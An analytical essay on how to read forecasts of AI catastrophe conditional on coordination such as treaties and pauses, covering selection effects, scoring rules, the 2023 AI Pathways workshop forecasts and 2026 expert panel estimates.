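# Forecasting AI outcomes under hypothetical coordination

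## What a forecast conditional on coordination asks

A conditional forecast is the probability that someone gives to an event, assuming that another event happens. In AI policy debates, people who argue for a pause in AI development, a treaty or a joint international project often base their case on two such forecasts, the probability of a very bad outcome if the world coordinates and the probability if it does not. Coordination here means joint action by AI developers or states to slow, limit or share AI development.

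A typical question is how likely it is that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if the United States and China sign a treaty limiting the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Call the catastrophe D and the treaty C. A forecaster who answers "5%" could mean any of three things, and the correct probabilities for the three can differ widely.

### Seeing, doing and looking back

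The plainest reading is the conditional probability P(D | C). The forecaster imagines learning, some years from now, that the treaty exists, and estimates how likely catastrophe is given that news. Two rival governments that signed such a treaty probably had a reason, perhaps an accident that frightened them both, so the news is also evidence about that reason, which bears on the risk too.

An interventional probability, written P(D | do C) in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the chance of catastrophe if someone deliberately brought the treaty about. A diplomat deciding whether to push for a treaty needs this number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on something as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. A drug trial does this when it assigns the drug by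 coin flip, so that a patient's education or insurance doesn't affect who takes it.

A counterfactual forecast estimates what would have happened if the past had been different. Suppose it is 2050, the two countries never signed, and disaster struck. To judge whether it would have struck if they had signed, a forecaster has to use what actually happened as evidence about what sort of world this was. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ranks the three kinds of question, from lowest to highest, as seeing, doing and imagining, and holds that information from a lower rank cannot settle a question at a higher one. For example, sales records alone do not show what would happen if the price were doubled. A drug trial does not show how a particular patient who took the drug would have fared without it, since nobody can run that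 patient's illness again.

An example in the encyclopedia entry shows how much an outcome's probability can depend on whether an action is merely observed or is imposed. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. Unknown to her, it makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on 12% of the others. But bananas don't cause her migraines, so if she chose whether to eat one regardless of the deficiency, her chance of a migraine would be 26% either way. A treaty might likewise be a symptom of conditions that affect AI outcomes.

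Forecasters on public policy face the same problem. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, consider two questions about American deaths from COVID-19, one conditional on a government mask mandate and one conditional on no mandate. A forecaster could be sure that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The paper's solution is to word the questions so that forecasters suppose the policy takes effect immediately, with all else equal in the short run. Immediacy matters because if the mandate started in a year, forecasters would first have to guess what would happen before then.

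The wording helps less with treaties than with masks. If a training limit appeared overnight between two governments that had not wanted one, it would probably constrain them only weakly, and a forecaster who takes the instruction literally has to allow for that. A forecaster who instead imagines willing signatories moves back towards P(D | C), because the scenario then includes whatever made them willing. A well-posed question about a treaty therefore has to state how the treaty comes about and who enforces it.

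### Scoring, and the branch that nobody scores

Researchers judge forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, its common modern form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Brier added the squares for yes and for no, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, even though it rained on exactly three of the ten occasions.

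The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *f* should expect a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, gives an example of an improper rule, in which your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes 80% should report 100%, which raises their expected score from 0.68 to 0.80.

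Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that rain followed only about half of those that gave it a probability of 80% to 100%. Showing this takes a long record, so a single forecast is hard to defend. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that when a superforecaster puts a ceasefire at 17%, the figure is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things and roughly 17% of them happened. Nobody has such a record on AI catastrophes.

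Conditional questions make the shortage worse. Metaculus (2023) introduced "conditional pairs" with an example about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its users gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if Bing did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the 44% branch, and no later event can show whether the 56% was a good forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for the conditions that can occur and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for those that cannot, and a forecast can be one without the other.

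A forecast conditional on a treaty is scored only if the treaty happens, so the less likely the treaty, the weaker the incentive to forecast carefully. Suppose the treaty has a 5% chance, and a forecaster who believes the risk under it is 10% carelessly writes 50%. On an ordinary question, that error would add 0.16 to the expected Brier score. Here it adds 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.008. Forecasts conditional on a treaty are also the ones its advocates most want.

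Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues describe a prediction of many COVID-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In the extreme case, officials act whenever the forecast exceeds one half and their action always works, so no single forecast can come true. A pair of conditional forecasts avoids this problem: many cases without distancing, few with it. This is a good reason to use conditional forecasts for AI risk, where a high risk estimate might help bring about a treaty. The approach works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition, and even then the usual scoring rules can create bad incentives. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 on a branch where the risk is 40% and about 0.02 where it is 2%. Forecasters who can influence policy therefore have an incentive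 to push for whichever branch is easier to predict.

Some questions will go unscored whether or not the condition is met. If D is human extinction, nobody would be left to score a "yes", and a "no" could not be scored until 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback on accuracy and the lack of good proxies as the main obstacles to forecasting in this field. So far, short-run accuracy has done little to show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and accuracy on those had almost no correlation with participants' views of risk by 2100. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance,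 and domain experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such figures. Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts when the answers are missing. Organisers split skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In a randomised experiment on questions that did have answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored under a proper scoring rule. However, the method rewards lazy guesses if everyone expects everyone else to make them, so organisers need at least one participant whom the rest know to be diligent. It also doesn't penalise mistakes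 that both groups share, which are a serious possibility on AI catastrophe because the forecasters have all read much the same arguments.

### The sum that the numbers must satisfy

A forecaster's numbers can fail even if nobody ever learns what happens, because they have to fit together. By the rules of probability,

P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + P(not C) × P(D | not C).

The overall probability of catastrophe is the average of its probabilities with and without coordination, weighted by how likely each branch is. Forecasts that follow rules of this kind are coherent. The overall figure must lie between the two branches, so a person who says 20% overall, 10% with coordination and 15% without has made an error. Its position between them also fixes the probability of the condition. For example, if a forecaster gives Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reaches its 5%, a 44% chance if it doesn't,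 and a 47% chance overall, that implies a 25% chance that Bing reaches its 5%.

Coherence is easy to test but is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a consistent set of numbers can still be wrong. Failing the test can be useful, though. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then considers a related question, estimates its probability and her forecast on each branch, and finds that these imply a 13% chance for the original event. Molly, who works at Metaculus, reasons that if thinking about the condition changed the expert's mind, the condition was probably worth thinking about. On that view, an incoherent first answer is a draft to revise, and it becomes a problem when a policy paper quotes it.

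The identity constrains only conditional probabilities. Interventional probabilities need not average to P(D), and a forecaster can pass the test perfectly while giving conditional forecasts that are wrong about what coordination would do.

### How an honest forecaster can make a good treaty look bad

This example uses invented figures for 10,000 possible versions of the coming decades. In 30% of them, accidents or alarming test results make the danger from AI plain, and the risk of catastrophe without coordination is 40%. In the rest, the danger is not plain and the risk without coordination is 4%. Coordination happens in half of the versions where the danger is plain and in 5% of the others. It halves the risk wherever it happens, to 20% and 2% respectively.

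| | Danger plain | Danger not plain | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| With coordination | 1,500 | 350 | 1,850 |
| Catastrophes among these | 300 | 7 | 307 |
| Without coordination | 1,500 | 6,650 | 8,150 |
| Catastrophes among these | 600 | 266 | 866 |

A forecaster who knows all of this and answers truthfully gives P(D | C) = 307/1,850, about 17%, and P(D | not C) = 866/8,150, about 11%, so catastrophe looks more likely with coordination than without it. These forecasts are coherent because 18.5% of 16.6% plus 81.5% of 10.6% is 11.7%, which matches 1,173 catastrophes in 10,000 worlds. They would also prove perfectly calibrated if anyone could observe enough worlds.

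If coordination happened in all 10,000 worlds, the 3,000 dangerous worlds would have 600 catastrophes and the other 7,000 would have 140, for a rate of 7.4%. If it happened in none of them, the counts would be 1,200 and 280, or 14.8%. Coordination therefore halves the risk, yet accurate conditional forecasts give a higher risk with coordination than without it. This is a selection effect, a difference that arises because the condition tends to occur in worlds that already differ. Here, danger is obvious in 81% of the worlds that coordinate and 18% of those that do not.

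The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely coordination is when the danger is obvious. If the chance of coordination in the calmer worlds rises from 5% to 20%, the two branches come out at 11.3% and 11.6%, so a measure that halves the risk appears to have almost no effect. Selection can also make coordination look better than it is. If coordination has no effect, and states achieve it in half of the calm worlds but only 5% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because a frantic race causes both danger and distrust, an honest forecaster will report a risk of about 5% with coordination and 20% without, even though coordination causes none of that fourfold difference. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* raises the same objection to betting markets on conditional questions, but people dispute how much it weakens markets whose prices determine the decision.

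The counterfactual reading gives 5.3%. Among the 8,150 worlds that did not coordinate, coordination would have cut catastrophes from 866 to 433. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places this quantity, the outcome under one treatment among cases that received another, on the top layer of Pearl's hierarchy. The figure is lower than 7.4% because most of the worlds that did not coordinate were calm.

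The figures given so far don't determine the probability that coordination would have prevented a catastrophe that occurred in an uncoordinated world. If coordination stops half of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur and never causes one, that probability is 50%. If the outcomes with and without coordination are instead independent draws within each type of world, it is 86%. Both assumptions fit every number in the table and give the same 14.8% and 7.4%.

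Forecasters can recover the effect of coordination from the conditional numbers by comparing forecasts within the worlds where danger is plain (20% against 40%) and within the calmer ones (2% against 4%), then weighting the two comparisons by how common each kind of world is. Pearl gives this as the general recipe when a single third factor influences both the condition and the outcome. Questions about AI seldom allow it in full. The wisdom of governments, the lead of one country over another and the difficulty of making AI systems safe may all affect both the chance of a treaty and the chance of disaster, and no questionnaire covers every such factor. Even a partial split, with separate forecasts for a world that has had a serious AI accident and one that has not, would remove some of the distortion.

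### Three tests for a pair of numbers

Readers can test a pair of forecasts about coordination in three ways. Accuracy is the most demanding test, because the condition for one of the forecasts must come true and the result must arrive soon enough to matter. Elections and laboratory trials meet both requirements, but a treaty between great powers has so far met neither, so readers have to use the forecaster's record on other subjects as indirect evidence.

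A study can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are coherent without knowing the outcome. The check requires P(C) and P(D) as well as the two conditional forecasts, so a study that collects only the conditional forecasts cannot do it.

Whether the gap between the forecasts with and without coordination can be read as the effect of coordination depends on how the question set the condition. If a coin flip decides whether coordination happens, the gap is an estimate of the effect. If forecasters were told to suppose immediate action with all else equal, the gap is a reasonable estimate to the extent that they followed the instruction. If the question just says "if", the reader has to consider what else would probably be true in a world where coordination happened, and whether that would raise or lower the forecast.

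## A 2023 workshop that put numbers on AI policies

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held AI Pathways, a two-day workshop on AI policy. The institute, a nonprofit, had just published an open letter that called for a six-month pause on leading AI development and drew more than 25,000 signatures in five weeks. The workshop aimed to find out which policies would most reduce the risk from AI, using probabilities instead of general arguments. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results.

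About 20 people took part, including AI researchers, policy specialists and forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting records. On average, 5 or 6 people answered each question, and Aldred gives the median of their answers. With so few answers, one person changing their mind can move a median by several points.

### Four futures and two kinds of question

The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society decides not to build AI much more capable than GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and enforces the decision through laws and norms. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational body owns the only superintelligent system and supports a global agreement that keeps rivals from building another. The other two scenarios have no such coordination. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies bring wide prosperity, but people hand over more and more decisions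 to AI, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The team working on the pause scenario also wrote a story of how the pause might come about. Terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads the United States to push for a treaty banning training runs above 10^28 operations. China resists, then joins to regain access to the supply of AI chips. In the story, China is also at least five years behind the leading models. A forecast made "given the pause" would therefore be conditional on the scandal and China's lag as well as the treaty.

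Participants next listed the developments most likely to push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers turned the most important ones into forecasting questions. Most of these questions asked either how likely a policy was if a certain event happened first, or how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy.

The main example of the first form concerned US limits on the computing power allowed in a training run. Participants gave such limits a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened before then, and 10% if not. They reasoned that a warning shot could win support for measures that were politically out of reach. If they were right, any forecast conditional on such limits would have a selection effect.

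The bar for a moderate catastrophe was low. The term covered any disaster, or several within 30 days, after which a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council publicly expressed concern. Participants put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, compared with 2% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

Participants also gave compute restrictions a 15% chance by 2027. If both questions meant the same policy, its chance by 2025 could be no higher than 15%. That chance is an average of the 10% estimate without a disaster and the 30% estimate with one, weighted by how likely a disaster is. To keep the average at or below 15%, the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2025 must be at most 25%, which is compatible with the group's estimate of 80% by 2030.

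### What a restriction on APIs would buy

The most striking numbers came from the second kind of question. Shortly before the workshop, developers had released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, programs that wrap a language model in code that gives it tasks and feeds its answers back to it. Some people feared that such an agent could improve its own wrapper, use the better wrapper to improve it again, and so on, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement. A wrapper usually sends requests to its model through an API (application programming interface), so a rule against models calling their own APIs might break the loop.

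The workshop estimated a 90% chance of this kind of self-improvement without API restrictions and a 67% chance with them. Adding export controls, which would ban anyone in the United States from releasing an open-source model above a set level of capability, lowered the estimate to 60%. The workshop put the chance of API restrictions by 2027 at 7% and the chance of both policies at 5%.

Together, the API forecasts imply an overall chance of self-improvement of

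0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% ≈ 88.4%.

Suppose a campaign raised the chance of API restrictions by 10 points, from 7% to 17%. If the restrictions cause the whole 23-point gap between the forecasts with and without them, the overall chance of self-improvement would fall by a tenth of that gap, or 2.3 points, to 86.1%. Getting the overall chance below 80% would require more than a 43% chance of restrictions.

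Aldred concludes that raising the chance of API restrictions is potentially a high-impact intervention for people worried about self-improving agents. The importance of the 2.3 percentage points depends on how often self-improvement ends badly, which the workshop did not publish a forecast for. Its 2% forecast for a global catastrophe by 2030 allows a rough guess. If all of that risk came from self-improving wrappers, and the 88.4% also referred to 2030, the campaign would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000.

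The forecasts also have an implication that Aldred does not draw. Picture 1,000 worlds that match them:

| | Worlds | With self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| API restrictions and export controls | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| API restrictions alone | 20 | 17 (about 85%) |
| All worlds with API restrictions | 70 | 47 (67%) |
| No API restrictions | 930 | 837 (90%) |

The second row follows from the first and third. API restrictions alone would lower the chance of self-improvement only from 90% to about 85%, and most of the apparent benefit comes from worlds that also have export controls. One plausible reason is that if powerful open-source models are available, people can run them on their own machines, where API restrictions don't apply. The numbers are consistent, because the 950 worlds with one policy or neither come out at 90%, matching the participants' estimate. However, the 85% is calculated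 from a small remainder, so it is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the group had given both policies a 4% chance instead of 5%, it would be 76%.

### Four companies at the frontier, or more than ten

Participants thought that compute restrictions would slightly increase the number of leading developers, because the top companies could no longer pull ahead by buying more computing power. They put the chance of more than 10 actors at the frontier in 2030 at 51% without restrictions and 68% with them. More developers could intensify the race, but the group that discussed this expected the slowdown in capabilities to have a larger effect.

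Another of the workshop's forecasts is hard to reconcile with this one. Participants gave a median forecast of 4 actors at the forefront of transformative AI, with quartiles of 2 and 7. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If the quartiles describe the group's uncertainty, participants thought there was about a 25% chance of more than 7 actors and a smaller chance of more than 10. But the two conditional forecasts imply at least a 51% chance of more than 10, and about 54% if the chance of restrictions is 15%.

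Different definitions might explain the gap. For the median of 4, an actor counts if it has done a training run within a factor of ten of the computing power that produced the first transformative AI. The other question is about 2030, and Aldred gives no such threshold for it. A looser definition of the frontier would include more companies, as would a few years for rivals to catch up. But these differences would have to be large enough to make an unlikely event probable. It could also be that different sets of five or six people answered the two questions, in which case the gap reflects disagreement among participants rather than inconsistency by any one of them.

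### The forecasts that have come due

Several deadlines have passed, and others are weeks away. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Event | Forecast | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US requires reports on large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | In force by January 2024, withdrawn in January 2025 |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
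| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4, by 2027 | 45% | Yes |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Depends on the wording |
| US limits on compute in training runs, by 2025 | 30% after a moderate catastrophe, 10% otherwise | No |
| US compute capacity restrictions, by 2027 | 15% | None on training runs |
| US API restrictions, by 2027 | 7% | None |
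| US-China treaty on transparency over large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Open |

The most instructive forecast gave a 15% chance of a reporting rule by 2026. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their training of the most powerful models. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied this requirement to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the department set other conditions. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the requirement was in force by January 2024, within nine months of the workshop. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If "by 2026"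 means at any time before 2026, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.72, which is very poor. If the rule had to be in force when 2026 began, the score is 0.02.

Two other outcomes are simpler. In the 2024 debates, Kamala Harris mentioned AI only in passing, and the candidates never argued about it. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest version matched GPT-4 on many standard tests. Meta published the model's weights but not its training data, so it might not count as open source under a strict definition.

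Whether the labs have made a joint commitment depends on how firm a commitment must be to count. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed safety commitments that the UK government announced. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below thresholds it has set. This is a joint commitment to constrain development, but it applies only in extreme circumstances that the companies define for themselves.

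More recent statements go further in tone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The leaders' proposals depended on one another's cooperation and, to an extent, on regulation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies have also promised to "self-police". A strict judge could still question what any company had committed to do, but the answer doesn't affect the score of a 50% forecast, which is 0.25 either way.

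Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who called for a slowdown in September 2026. The workshop had estimated about a 25% chance that he would publicly oppose AI racing by 2025, so his call came too late to count. The estimates for the American and Chinese presidents were 8.5% and 5%. Judging these forecasts requires a rule for what counts as a stance against racing, and Aldred gives none.

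The forecasts of US restrictions look likely to resolve "no". In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for advanced models, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Chip export rules are a slightly less clear case. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits Chinese customers' computing capacity, but Aldred describes compute restrictions as a cap on what training runs may use.

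If API restrictions do not arrive, the 67% and 60% forecasts can never be scored. The 90% forecast should be scorable, since its condition held, but Aldred gives no deadline and doesn't say how much a wrapper must improve. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A generous judge would probably say that agents had begun improving their own wrappers long before then. A judge who expected a runaway process would want to see more, and the published wording supports either view.

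The treaty forecast runs to 2030. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans made two months later for a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods. They also agreed then that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of this is a treaty that opens either country's training runs to the other. But the plan to share testing methods brings them closer to such a treaty than they were in 2023, and the 16% forecast does not look unreasonable.

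### Low resilience, and the case for trying

Aldred asks readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience" and not as fully authoritative. A resilient forecast would change little with more evidence or thought. These forecasts came from a handful of people over two days, and an organisation that campaigned for a pause helped frame the questions. The 67% figure came from about six people's first answers, so a policy paper that quoted it without the caveat would make it look more reliable than it is.

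Better wording would have helped the workshop at least as much as more participants. Many of its questions were published only as a phrase and a year. Metaculus had already run a longer AI tournament with 111 questions, some about events more than six years away. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), 69 of them had been resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

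Such workshops still seem worth holding despite these faults. An advocate who says that API restrictions would make AI safer is claiming both that the policy would work and that a campaign could bring it about. The workshop put a number on each claim, and the 7% was at least as informative as the 67%. The numbers can also reveal weaknesses that a written policy argument could easily hide, such as how little API restrictions seem to achieve alone. And because participants gave probabilities in 2023, anyone can now see that they gave just 15% to a reporting rule that the US government adopted that year.

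## Forecasts for slower AI progress and for deliberate pauses

The 2023 workshop asked a few people what particular policies would do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, asks the broader question of how dangerous AI would be if it improved slowly or quickly. It puts such questions to a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the general public from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

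In the slow scenario, as the institute summarises it, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The outcome in question is a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
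|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk from "moving from the slow world to the rapid world". That phrase makes the change sound as if a government could cause or prevent it, and an advocate of a pause might well cite the table as evidence that a pause would remove eight percentage points of risk by 2100.

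### A stalled world and a paused world

The table doesn't support that reading, because AI progress could be slow for reasons unrelated to restraint. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, a natural explanation to someone forecasting in spring 2026 would be that the methods stalled. Perhaps larger training runs stopped producing better models, or nobody found a way to make AI reliable on long tasks. In that world no company can build a dangerous system, so there is no race to win and nothing worth stealing.

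A pause would leave all of those possibilities open, because the chips and the researchers' knowledge would remain and any country that didn't sign the treaty could carry on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine this problem for one kind of limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree on common limits for models, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and his co-authors expect companies under such a limit to keep discovering better algorithms that they may not yet use. Someone could leak or steal these discoveries, and a company that broke the limit could quickly return to near the original trend. Larsen and his co-authors call the unused store an "overhang" and think almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. The overhang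 would be much smaller if progress had slowed because methods stalled.

They support Pachocki's proposal anyway. An overhang does net harm only if the burst of progress at the end does more harm than the extra time before it does good, and governments might keep the limits in place or lift them gradually. A pause could also do better than a stall of the same length. Governments able to agree on a pause would probably have inspectors and would probably spend some of the time on safety research, which there is less reason to do in a world that is slow by accident. So the eight points could overestimate or underestimate what a pause would achieve, for the same reason that the earlier comparison using 10,000 invented worlds was misleading.

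The experts on the panel seem to have treated the scenarios as evidence about what sort of world they were in. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, yet the experts expected the slow world to remain five times safer for the following seventy years. If slow progress up to 2030 were only a delay, rapid progress could arrive in 2033 and leave most of the century for things to go wrong. The forecast makes more sense if slow progress is a sign that powerful AI is hard to build. A pause that ended in 2030 would not show that.

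The second feature appears in the cybercrime forecasts. The institute asked for the losses that Americans would report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a gap that faster AI could easily cause. But the same experts forecast different losses for 2026 too, $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, though more than a third of that year had already passed. Rapid progress in the remaining months could account for some of that gap. The rest seems to be inference from the scenario, since if AI turns out to be very powerful in 2030, it was probably already more useful to criminals in 2026 than it seemed. A treaty signed next year wouldn't produce that part of the gap, because it can't change what happened in 2026.

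The rapid figures also give a rough estimate of how much a pause would reduce risk if nobody made any use of it. Between 2050 and 2100 the risk rises from 5% to 10%, or about a tenth of a point a year. If a ten-year pause delayed the whole rapid path by ten years and changed nothing else, the risk by 2100 would be about 9%, the level otherwise reached by 2090. That is a reduction of one point of the eight. The calculation assumes that risk rises evenly after 2050 and ignores any risk during the pause. Any larger reduction would have to come from what people did with the ten years.

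### What the gap can still tell a policymaker

In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. A pause would directly give them more time. If lack of time were the only difference between the faster and slower scenarios, a long enough pause would reduce the risk by much of the gap between them.

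The institute claims only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress in the near term, which in statistics means that the evidence narrows the possible sizes of an effect without fixing one. This is a fair description of the table, which makes it unlikely that the experts think speed is harmless but leaves open how much of the eight points a deliberate slowdown would recover.

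One selection effect looks weak here. AI progress might be slow because a war or a depression had wrecked the chip industry, and such a world would probably face more danger from other sources too. The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100, against 10% for AI alone, which leaves about 5% for everything else. If progress is slow, the median expert put the risk from AI at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. That implies a total of a little under 7%, which again leaves about 5% for everything else. Mixing medians in this way is crude, but the result suggests that the experts did not picture the slow world as one crippled by some other disaster. It does not show whether they pictured one where AI methods had stalled.

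The 10% forecast for the rapid world already includes some worlds that coordinate, so it isn't the risk without coordination either. Some forecasters thought a catastrophe on that scale unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. The share of worlds that coordinate depends on how soon such a warning comes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that, if such an event happened, it would come by 2035. Together these imply roughly a 31% chance of a warning on that scale by 2035, and rapid progress would presumably raise it. If the rules that followed did any good, the risk in a rapid world that never coordinated would be higher than 10%.

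### Whether the slow scenario still fits

AI has advanced a lot since the panel finished answering in June. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. In a comment included in the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have now signed, the researcher John Schulman wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence.

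AI in December 2026 is already more than a capable assistant, so the slow scenario no longer describes the present and isn't plausible for 2030. The rapid scenario hasn't arrived either, because it also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks, and robots don't.

This changes what the slow forecast means, because AI could be a mere assistant in 2030 only if the world lost abilities that it now has or forbade people to use them. A slow 2030 would now suggest a severe ban or a war that destroyed the supply of chips, whereas in May it would have suggested that the methods had stalled. A panel answering the same question today would consider different scenarios and think about restraint much more than it did in the spring. Anyone who quotes the 2% as the risk under a pause should also account for the fact that a pause beginning today would freeze AI well above the level assumed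 in the 2% estimate.

### A restriction that did not count

Another question in the same wave was more closely related to coordination. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or limit an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

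On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) that Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days, and that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's too. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. It said it would watch whether events around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met the criteria.

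The ruling follows the question's wording, which produces odd results. The question would have resolved "yes" if officials had delayed a minor chatbot's launch by a week and cited safety, but it did not resolve that way when they removed some of the strongest models in the world for nearly three weeks.

The forecasters had disagreed about almost exactly this point. Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and those who expected an early restriction took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They expected the first restriction no earlier than August 2026, when new powers under the EU's AI Act would take effect. Those who expected a later one argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom stop its publication, and that voluntary restraint by companies would replace state action. In June the government acted quickly, as the first group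 expected, but after release, as the second group's argument implied. A forecaster could have been right about how governments would behave and still have lost points on the question, or been wrong and gained them.

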